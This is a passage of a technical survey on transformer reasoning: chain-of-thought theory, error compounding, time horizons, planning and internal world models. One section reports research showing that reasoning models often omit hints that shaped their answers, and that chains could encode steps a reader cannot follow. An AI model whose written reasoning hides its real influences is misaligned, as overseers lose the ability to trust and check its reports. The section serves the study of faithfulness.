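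These proofs also let the precision of the model's arithmetic grow with the length of the text. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, proved that no single transformer with fixed precision can do arithmetic on inputs of every length, even with a chain of thought. On a long enough sum such as $1+1+\dots+1$, rounding makes positions look alike and turns small attention weights into zero. A laptop with fixed memory isn't Turing-complete by this standard either. Qiao and colleagues also proved that an agent built from such transformers can simulate any Turing machine if it has external memory and simple tools.

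For chains of limited length, the extra size needed is modest. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a transformer with $\tfrac{5r}{2}+8$ layers that simulates a given Turing machine for up to $2^r$ tokens. For about a million tokens, that is 58 layers.

### Learning to write longer chains

All these results show that suitable weights exist but, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out, not that training would find them. Developers can train a model only on chains of limited length, so the method it learns also has to work on longer ones.

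Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, study this with an idealized model of learning. The learner sees every correct chain up to a certain length and picks a transformer that fits them all, preferring simple ones. It succeeds if, once the training chains are long enough, the chosen transformer also continues much longer chains correctly. They prove that with a fixed vocabulary and standard positional encodings, success can be guaranteed only for problems in TC0, however long the chains are. Under the usual conjecture about TC0, this excludes tracking the cups. The theorem doesn't establish how much longer the test chains must be before the model fails.

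In the proof, Alice has the prompt and Bob has to write the chain. The transformers this learner converges to use the prompt mainly through counts, such as the number of 1s. Alice can send Bob all the counts he needs in a message whose length grows only as $\log n$. There are only polynomially many such messages, so a constant-depth circuit can store the final answer for each one. The circuit doesn't have to work through Bob's chain, so the chain's length makes no difference.

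This is consistent with the Turing machine result. Weights that simulate the machine exist, but they rely on finding the last visit to a cell, and the idealized learner doesn't learn to do this in texts longer than its training examples.

Even for a problem inside TC0, the format of the chain matters. For the parity of 1101, an obvious chain gives the running parity after each bit, with O for odd and E for even, which is O E E O. To write the third letter, the model has to find the third bit, and transformers often fail to locate items by position in texts longer than those in training.

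Kraus and colleagues' chain records only changes in parity. It begins with E for even, because zero is even, and switches between E and O once for each 1, so an input with three 1s gives E O E O. The model stops adding letters when it has written one more than the number of 1s in the input. It then writes a separator, copies the last letter, O, as its answer, and ends. This requires only the count of 1s, the count of letters written and the most recent tokens.

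### Position markers and records of change

For harder problems, Kraus and colleagues add a unique marker token to each position. The chain can then refer to a position by its marker, so the model doesn't have to count to find it.

They also have the model record each change of value together with the old value. Suppose a cell starts with A and the chain records the changes A→B, B→A and A→B. The model can find the present symbol without knowing which record came last. For each symbol $\tau$, it calculates

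$$B_\tau=I_\tau+\sum_{\sigma\neq\tau}N_{\sigma\to\tau}-\sum_{\sigma\neq\tau}N_{\tau\to\sigma},$$

where $I_\tau$ is 1 if the cell started with $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, and $N_{\sigma\to\tau}$ is the number of changes from $\sigma$ to $\tau$. For A this gives $1+1-2=0$, and for B it gives $0+2-1=1$, so the cell contains B.

With both additions, the idealized learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine. Simulating each step of a one-tape machine takes four tokens. The proof assumes an unlimited supply of markers, but Kraus and colleagues note that for a real model, whose context is limited, a number of markers equal to half the context length would be enough. They don't prove that ordinary training would find the solution.

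Their experiments suggest that it sometimes does. They trained transformers with 25 million parameters on problems of length up to 30 and tested them on lengths up to 60. On parity, models using the change-based chain generalized well to twice the training length, while those using the obvious chain failed. On the cups task, chains with markers worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding records of changes improved the results further. Markers also helped models work out whether logical formulas are true. These results come from the best three training runs for each format, chosen partly by their performance on longer problems. When the training length for the cups task was 50, only one run generalized.

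The same ideas helped three existing models of 7 to 70 billion parameters without further training. Prompts that used ordinary numbers as markers generally improved accuracy on the cups and on logical formulas, especially longer ones. The models also gave the final values of a program's variables much more accurately when comments listed each old and new value.

In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved that gradient descent, the standard training method, can teach a one-layer transformer to track rearrangements step by step, a task believed to lie outside TC0. Kraus and colleagues explain that this is compatible with their own theorem because Huang and colleagues give each step its own identifier, so the vocabulary grows with the problem.

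How well the model handles problems longer than those it trained on depends on the task. If the start and end of a step determine which action took place, as with turning a dial, the model generalizes to much longer problems. If many actions could produce the same change, as when different shuffles move a cup from place 1 to place 2, the model reaches only a fixed multiple of the training length. Huang and colleagues proved that the model can go further by training on its own solutions, which doubles the length it can handle at each stage.

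### Whether the written text is the reasoning

Levy and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is better understood as stored state, like the whiteboard, than as an explanation of how the model reached its answer, though it often reads like one. Their example is a program that computes each Catalan number, part of a sequence used in counting problems, from the ones before. To reach the sixth, it writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program needs the earlier numbers to calculate 42, but they don't show how it did the calculation.

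The text can also leave out steps. Another program could compute two numbers at a time and write only every second one, giving 1, 5, 42. A third could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one back. Its chain would look wrong to a human reader but work just as well. Similarly, when a model writes "I need to reconsider this approach", those words could have a function in its calculation that has little to do with reconsidering.

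Such codes are possible, but that doesn't mean models commonly use them. Levy and colleagues themselves suggest that training on human text may lead models to use words in roughly their ordinary sense. There is stronger evidence that chains leave things out.

Many of the experiments add a hint to a question, such as a remark that suggests a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, the researchers check whether the chain mentions the hint. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports that Yanda Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models rarely mentioned hints that had influenced them. It also describes work by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who used probes on a model's activations to predict whether it would use the hint, before it had written any of its chain. The probes were as accurate as another language model that read the whole chain.

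No single percentage describes how faithful chains of thought are, because the rate at which they omit hints varies widely. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, and it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) found that results also depend on the classifier used to decide whether a chain counts as faithful.

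Hint experiments also use questions on which the model can take a shortcut. If the hint supplies the answer, the model may have little need for the chain. In a long series of swaps, by contrast, the model has to keep track of the cups somewhere. A chain can therefore be essential for reaching some answers even if it explains others poorly.

### Prediction "dressed up" as thought

Federico Nanni, a data scientist at the Alan Turing Institute, accepts that asking a model to think step by step often produces the right answer. But in Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'* (2026), Nanni calls this a trick and denies that the model reasons as people do, describing the process as only next-token prediction "dressed up as a chain of thought".

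The model produces the chain one token at a time, like any other text, but the chain affects what the model can do. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* reports experiments in which written steps greatly improved accuracy on tasks such as combining rearrangements, especially for models with few layers. Extra computing time alone doesn't explain the theoretical gain. Padding the prompt with filler tokens leaves the model within TC0, whereas polynomially many written steps let it solve every problem solvable in polynomial time, because the written tokens carry results from one pass to the next.

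Nanni could still be right about particular answers. Levy and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained models to write irrelevant chains and still answer correctly. A researcher can test whether a step matters by changing it, as Lanham and colleagues did with Claude models when they cut chains short, reworded them and inserted mistakes. If an inserted mistake leads to a correspondingly wrong answer, the model was using that step, as reasoning in the stronger sense requires.

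### Reasoning in vectors

Some researchers have removed the words from the intermediate steps. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2025), Hao and colleagues feed the vector from the model's last layer directly into its first layer as the next input, without choosing a token in between.

Passing on a vector instead of a token lets each step convey much more information. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 65,536. The model can also keep several possibilities open where a written chain would have to pick one. In such a model, text is no longer the only thing that carries results from one step to the next. But nobody can read the intermediate steps, so researchers have to use probes and interventions to find out what they contain.

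## Generating text from left to right

A written chain of thought lets a model build on its earlier tokens, but the program never goes back to change them, so a mistake stays in the context and can affect every later step. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that this makes long correct answers practically impossible.

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides, pictures all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. If each new token has probability $e$ of leaving the smaller tree, then

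$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

for an answer of $n$ tokens. With $e=0.001$, this is about 37% at 1,000 tokens and 0.005% at 10,000. Training can make $e$ smaller, but halving it only doubles the length at which answers start to fail. The slide calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

This argument is about generating text from left to right, which recurrent networks also do. Diffusion language models, many of which are also transformers, fill in a whole passage over several rounds, so the argument doesn't apply to them in this form.

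### Three assumptions

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and points out that it assumes $e$ is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

Whether the assumption about recovery holds depends on what it means to leave the tree of correct answers. If it means writing something false, models do it fairly often, but they can also write "that's wrong" and correct themselves. If it means reaching a point from which no correct answer is possible, recovery is impossible by definition, but few tokens have that effect as long as the model can still add a correction. Neither meaning makes errors both common and permanent, as the argument requires.

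Miranda proposes comparing LeCun's formula with a model in which text that has gone wrong can get back on track. If that happens with probability $r$ at each token, the chance of being on track after $n$ tokens is

$$P_n=\frac{r}{e+r}+\frac{e}{e+r}(1-e-r)^n.$$

With $r=0$, this reduces to LeCun's formula. With $e=0.001$ and $r=0.01$ (invented numbers), the probability levels off at 91%, even for answers of 10,000 tokens. A program that checks each step of a proof can make recovery more likely, because the system can discard a bad step and try another.

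A better version of LeCun's argument doesn't assume a fixed error rate. The blog post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* quotes it from a commenter called Razied. In pretraining, a model learns how people continue text that people wrote. Suppose the model is analysing a chess game and writes that a queen has been captured when it hasn't. Chess books rarely contain such mistakes, so the model has seen few examples of what should come next. It continues as if the queen were gone, which takes the analysis even further from the text it was trained on. Razied thought that fixing this would require a collection of model mistakes with corrections, many times larger than the internet.

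Reinforcement learning provides some of this experience without anyone having to write it down. The model trains on its own output, including its mistakes, and is rewarded if it still reaches the right answer. LeCun replies in the interview that developers can train a system on the questions most people ask but never on the enormous number of unusual ones. His argument is about how well training generalizes, and it would apply just as much to a system that produced its whole answer at once.

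In the discussion under the post, Razied calculated that if a model's probabilities differ even slightly per token from those of human text, the probability of the model's output as human writing falls exponentially with length. This is correct, but the same is true of two human authors with slightly different styles. A text can be very unlikely to come from a particular author without containing any errors.

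### Models that read their own mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

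When the models had to answer without written working, all but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. If a model has a constant accuracy $p$ per step and never recovers, its chance of a perfect run falls to $s$ after about

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. At 99% accuracy, it would take 69 turns to fall to one half. The models did worse than that because their accuracy dropped as the task went on.

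The drop might come from the growing context or from the models' own earlier errors. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers with made-up ones, some of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when the whole history was correct, but got worse as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It is a plausible result of next-token training, since a record full of wrong sums is more likely to continue with another wrong sum. Self-conditioning also means that errors are not independent and that LeCun's formula is too optimistic for these models.

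Reasoning versions of Qwen3 didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. The software also removed their written reasoning from earlier turns, which may have reduced the influence of those turns. Deleting old turns also helped models that don't write out their reasoning, but telling them to check their answers did not completely solve the problem.

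Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written working, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add more than six. With it, DeepSeek-R1 could add more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432, and GPT-5 could add 2,176. If GPT-5 had a constant error rate and never recovered from its errors, that rate would be about one in 10,000 steps. So even if all three assumptions held, the formula would rule out long answers only if $e$ had a lower limit, and the argument doesn't provide one.

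Adding numbers is a simple task, and in principle a model could do much of it in parallel. Sinha and colleagues describe their results as observations about current models, not inherent properties of transformers.

### How long a task models can finish

The evaluation organisation METR tests models on more realistic tasks, mostly in software. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates: 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The last estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks METR had.

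METR published a new set of measurements in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. The models did worse on the tasks that require judgement. METR also asked the models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

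The trend is more certain than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how METR estimates human completion times. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for models, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

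Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is a low standard and doesn't show that a model is reliable. Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that on real work inside OpenAI, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. Both points matter for how useful the models are, but neither shows that success falls exponentially with task length.

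Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, did find that pattern. An agent with a constant chance of failing during each minute of human working time fitted METR's data well. But Ord has since changed position. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts that the failure rate probably falls. The new analysis, by Gus Hamilton, uses a curve that can be written as

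$$S(t)=2^{-(t/T)^\kappa},$$

where $S(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$ and $T$ is the time horizon. If $\kappa=1$, the failure rate is constant, as in LeCun's formula. *The Half-Life Tax* gives Hamilton's estimates of $\kappa$ as about 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and 0.37 for people. On a task ten times as long as its horizon, an agent with $\kappa=1$ would succeed 0.1% of the time and one with $\kappa=0.7$ about 3%. On a task a tenth as long, the second agent would do worse, at 87% against 93%.

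This doesn't prove that agents correct their errors. The failure rate would also seem to fall if some tasks suited an agent throughout and others didn't, because the long tasks it completed would mostly be those that suited it. The units differ too, since METR counts human minutes and LeCun counts tokens.

### Learning to plan from correct beginnings

In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan focus on training instead. During pretraining, the model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it, a method called teacher forcing. They argue that this can stop a model from learning to plan, even if it never makes an error that could build up.

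Their example is the path-star task. Several arms of equal length extend from a start node, and the model has to write out the arm that ends at a given target. Suppose the start is 7, one arm runs 7–3–9–4 and the other runs 7–5–1–8. The input contains the connections in random order (1–8, 7–3, 9–4, 5–1, 7–5, 3–9) and the target, 4. The model should write 7, 3, 9, 4.

The only decision comes after 7, where the model has to choose between 3 and 5. It can find the right answer by working backwards from the target, 4, which comes after 9, which comes after 3. The later steps are easy during training. When the model has to predict 9, it is already given the correct 3, so it only needs to find the connection that begins with 3.

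The model soon learns this shortcut, and the easy tokens then provide no further training signal. Only the first choice still trains it to look ahead, and that isn't enough for it to learn to work backwards. When it generates text, the model picks an arm at random and follows it perfectly, so with $D$ arms it succeeds with probability $1/D$.

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, found that small changes make the task learnable. Frydenlund trained small eight-layer transformers from scratch. With the standard method, they failed even on graphs with nine nodes. But they could learn the task after any of several changes to training:

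- hiding or replacing some of the correct earlier tokens
- training on branching trees and testing on the original graphs
- using a random node on the arm as the target, instead of always the last one
- mixing graphs of different sizes

Nearly all the methods Frydenlund tried kept ordinary next-token prediction. Some also left the shortcut available, so the shortcut alone can't make the task unlearnable. Frydenlund thinks the successful changes work by breaking the task into smaller versions of itself. For instance, if the target is sometimes 9, the model can first learn to work back one step and then extend the method to two.

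Another experiment suggests that choosing an arm isn't the main difficulty. Some models had to start by pairing each arm's first node with its last. They wrote the correct first node but usually couldn't work out which last node belonged to it, although that requires only following the connections.

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture more broadly that the same failure affects more complex planning, such as writing stories. Frydenlund concludes that this conjecture is unfounded or at least extremely limited, though every one of Frydenlund's methods stopped working as the graphs grew. The original result is still an example of how giving a model the correct beginning of an answer during training can hide what it needs to learn. But it is weak evidence about ordinary text, where the meanings of words help to show what belongs together and problems come in many sizes.

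### One token at a time, but how far ahead?

Producing one token at a time doesn't imply looking only one token ahead. Someone predicting the next word after "For breakfast she ate" has to choose between "a" and "an", and the right probabilities depend on which foods might follow. In general, any probability distribution over whole texts can be written as a series of next-token probabilities:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

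So writing from left to right doesn't rule out any kind of text, including text whose beginning depends on its end. Calculating the probabilities is the difficult part, because the model may have to work out much of the later text to get the next token right.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for this kind of foresight in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it write a rhyming second line, which it ended with "rabbit". The researchers examined features, which are patterns of activation that seem to stand for particular concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

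They then changed those features at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they put in "green" instead, it wrote a different line that led naturally to "green". The words before the ending had changed to suit it, so the model was using the planned word to build the line. If it had only looked for a rhyme when it got to the end, changing the features at the line break should not have had this effect.

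The experiment has limits. The features come from a simplified copy of the model's workings, and the method explains only some prompts. Rhyme also gives a writer an unusually good reason to choose the ending first, and the model had to plan only one line ahead. Jatin Nainani and colleagues ran a similar poetry test on Google's small Gemma-2-2B in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) and found that it improvised. On programming problems, the same model switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next.

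Newer models can do much more before they answer. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's model on tasks it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The model's time horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, although it solved so many of the tasks that the estimate is rough. It did much better than earlier models on problems with several dependent steps, such as following a chain of look-ups. This shows that a short answer can depend on a lot of hidden computation, but not that the model plans its sentences.

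### Training a model to look further

In the interview, LeCun predicted that future systems would plan an answer in a form independent of language before putting it into words, and would be designed very differently from today's language models. His startup, AMI Labs, is developing systems that predict the consequences of actions in an abstract representation, according to the publication Transformer. Other researchers have kept the transformer and changed its training.

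In multi-token prediction, the model has to predict several of the following tokens from each position, which weakens shortcuts like the one in the path-star task. At 7, the model must predict 9 and 4 as well as 3, so it can't rely on seeing the correct 3. Frydenlund's most successful method was related. It trained the model to rank the remaining nodes of the correct arm in order, above all other nodes, and it worked on somewhat larger graphs than the other methods. In DeepSeek's version of multi-token prediction, extra modules predict the later tokens during training, and developers can discard them afterwards.

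In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) have the model look ahead during use as well. In their small Sudoku example, the first empty cell could contain 1 or 3, but a later cell can contain only 3, so the first must be 1. A model that fills in the cells in order has to consider the later cell before it writes anything.

At chosen points, before writing the next token, their model takes several steps in vectors instead of tokens, as in Hao and colleagues' method. Training compares each of these hidden steps with the token that actually comes that many places later. The hidden steps can also attend to one another in both directions, so what the model computes about a later cell can change its prediction for an earlier one.

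This raised accuracy from 12.5% to 35.5% on full 9×9 Sudokus and from 78% to 93.5% on 4×4 ones. The gain on mazes was much smaller, from 18.5% to 21.5%. Padding with the same number of blank tokens, which gives no practice in looking ahead, made no difference on the 9×9 Sudokus and raised accuracy on the 4×4 ones to 86%.

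## What is found inside trained models

A transformer that predicts well may have a world model, or it may have learned many surface associations that produce the same predictions. The belief-state experiments found something like a world model in transformers trained on simple random processes. The board game Othello is a richer test, with far too many possible games for a model to memorise.

### A board learned from lists of moves

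In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves records only where each disc went, and a disc may change colour many times afterwards.

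Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of Othello moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares where a disc can be played. They did not tell the model that the squares formed a grid or that the game had two colours. They trained one version on about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. In new games, the championship version's most probable next move was illegal 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the random-game version and 93.29% for an untrained model.

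Every game begins with one of four moves. To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues removed all games with one particular opening, about a quarter of all possible games, from the training data and then tested the model on them. It still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer of the network, compared with about 27% when the network was untrained. A two-layer probe did much better, getting 1.7% wrong on the trained network and 26.2% on the untrained one.

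### What a probe can establish

A two-layer probe is itself a small neural network, so it might work out the answer instead of finding it in the model. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Suppose a probe has to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. It could score well just by learning that "walk" is usually a verb, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, even if the model's activations contained nothing about grammar. In a control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "walk" might always count as a preposition, and trains the same probe to predict those labels. Only the probe can have learned them. The useful figure is then

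$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

If a probe got 95% of the real labels right and 90% of the random ones, its accuracy would mostly reflect its own ability to memorise. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were about as accurate as larger probes but more selective, meaning that the gap between their accuracy on real and random labels was wider.

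The control task may be too easy to be a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but always has the same label in the control task. Li and colleagues used a different kind of control, an untrained network. Its activations also carry some information about the moves, so a probe that could work out the board by itself should have succeeded there too.

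Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Millière and Buckner describe follow-up work on Othello in which deeper models used their representation of the board but shallow models did not.

### Editing the board

Li and colleagues therefore changed the model's internal representation of the board. They took a partly played game and picked one square, say E6, which held a white disc. At the last move, they adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified E6 as black, and repeated this at each later layer so that the model couldn't restore the original colour from earlier information. If the model uses this representation, its predictions should now match the legal moves on the altered board.

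The model's predictions closely matched the legal moves on the altered board. Li and colleagues compared the $N$ legal moves with the model's $N$ most probable moves and counted every missing or illegal one. Over 1,000 cases, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no legal game could produce, and the average was 0.06. The model can't have learned the legal moves for those boards by seeing them in training.

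Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the linear probes had failed. The model doesn't label discs as black or white. It labels them as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, so the label of every disc switches after each move. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to look for "mine", "yours" and "empty", accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. They could also edit the board with a single addition:

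$$x'=x+\alpha\,p,$$

where $x$ is the vector in the residual stream, $p$ is the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. This worked as well as Li and colleagues' more complicated method, with an average of 0.10 errors. Pushing a square towards "empty" made the model predict as if nobody had played there.

They also found that the model's internal board did not fully explain its predictions. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so a rougher rule may be enough to predict them. Editing the board still changed the predictions in late positions, which suggests that the model uses both the board and a rougher rule at once.

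The result also holds for other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned the layout of the board. But Othello is a favourable case, because its rules are exact and the training data contained only Othello games.

### Good directions from an impossible map

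In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that predicting legal moves is a poor test. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until every column is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are hardly ever full.

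Researchers trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, using the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north, north-west, east". The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Some models trained on the shortest routes, some on near-shortest routes that imitated the effects of traffic, and some on random wandering. Nearly all the next turns the models predicted were legal. The model trained on shortest routes produced the shortest possible route 97% of the time.

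Vafa and colleagues use two stricter tests from automata theory. The compression test takes two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination, and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two routes that lead to different situations, and checks whether the model identifies the continuations that are legal after only one of them. A perfect map scores 1 on both tests. The model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 on compression and 0.20 on distinction. The model trained on random routes scored nearly 1 on distinction but only 0.50 on compression.

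Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-route model. The map had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors by a model with an otherwise accurate map wouldn't explain this, because when they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan.

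The problem became apparent in use when the researchers created detours by replacing some turns with random legal ones. With 1% of turns replaced, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%, and with 10% replaced, it fell to 8%. The random-route model performed well until detours became very frequent.

They found a similar gap in GPT-4. It solved all their puzzles about who sits in which of three seats, but scored only 0.21 on compression. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues would be consistent with each set.

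### The map inside the taxi model

A strange map reconstructed from a model's routes could mean that the model's internal map is strange, or that its internal map is good but it loses track of its location. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-route model to find out which. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from these activations with at least 90% accuracy. They then ran an intervention like the one in the Othello experiment, replacing the representation of the taxi's location with that of another intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the model chose the turn that would be correct from the new location. When they inserted the representation of a random intersection instead, it did so in only 8%.

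A map must represent how places connect as well as the places themselves. Klein distinguishes a picture of a network, which contains the information about its connections, from a data structure that a program can use to follow them. Beckmann and colleagues tested for the connections by activating one intersection, giving the model a turn and checking which intersections became more active. The correct neighbour ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. The model also represented the direction of the destination. Removing this representation left its turns legal but made it much worse at reaching distant places.

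The model failed mainly because it lost track of the taxi's position. It represents thousands of intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their representations overlap. On the long routes in Vafa and colleagues' tests, the signal for the current intersection could become weak enough for the signal for a wrong one to interfere with it. Most mix-ups still led to legal moves, because intersections with the same legal turns had similar representations. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal throughout a route, the share of routes without illegal moves rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

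That helps but does not fully solve the problem, and the map itself depended on the training data. The table shows some of Vafa and colleagues' scores beside the share of intersections that Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify inside each model.

| Training routes | Compression score | Valid routes with 10% random detours | Intersections identified |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 8% | 12.7% |
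| Near-shortest | 0.05 | 3% | 17.1% |
| Random | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

Vafa and colleagues' original conclusion still looks right for the two models trained on efficient routes. A model trained only on such routes can do well without learning much about the streets outside them.

Changing what the model is trained to predict can also help. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that attention lets a transformer look up any earlier token, so ordinary training does little to make it summarise where it is. They add a second task, in which a small network predicts the transformer's next final-layer vector from the current vector and the next token. When Beckmann and colleagues tried this on a smaller random-route model, the share of street connections they could recover rose from 81.9% to 94.8%, but the compression score rose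 only from 0.52 to 0.56.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer could get from Kepler to Newton. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also accounts for much else:

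$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant.

Researchers trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly ($R^2>0.9999$). They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, reasoning that a model which had learned Newton's mechanics should learn to do this from a few examples. A separate program searched for the formula that best described the model's answers.

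The formula differed across five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. The same procedure found the correct law when a simple predictor received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the examples contained enough information. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a collection of rules for particular tasks.

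They also applied their method to Othello. When they trained models on new tasks about the board, the models tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. But Beckmann and colleagues found both this kind of grouping and an accurate map in the taxi model, so grouping by legal moves doesn't show that a model represents nothing else.

Three commercial models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also did badly in a small test. Each received the positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without being told what the values measured, and had to fill in the rest. The models can state Newton's law, but they mostly did not use it here.

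### Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the orbit model's failure partly to its input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a token. At the start of training, the vectors for neighbouring intervals are as unrelated as those for distant ones, so the model has to learn which positions are close together. It had learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it couldn't calculate gravity.

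Liu and colleagues gave their transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. The model now predicted orbits well, but by Kepler's method. When it was given 100 earlier positions, its activations encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2\approx0.998$) and the force less well (about 0.9).

They then limited the model to the last two positions. Over a short time $\Delta t$, a planet's next position is approximately

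$$\vec r_{t+1}\approx 2\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1}+\vec a_t\,\Delta t^2,$$

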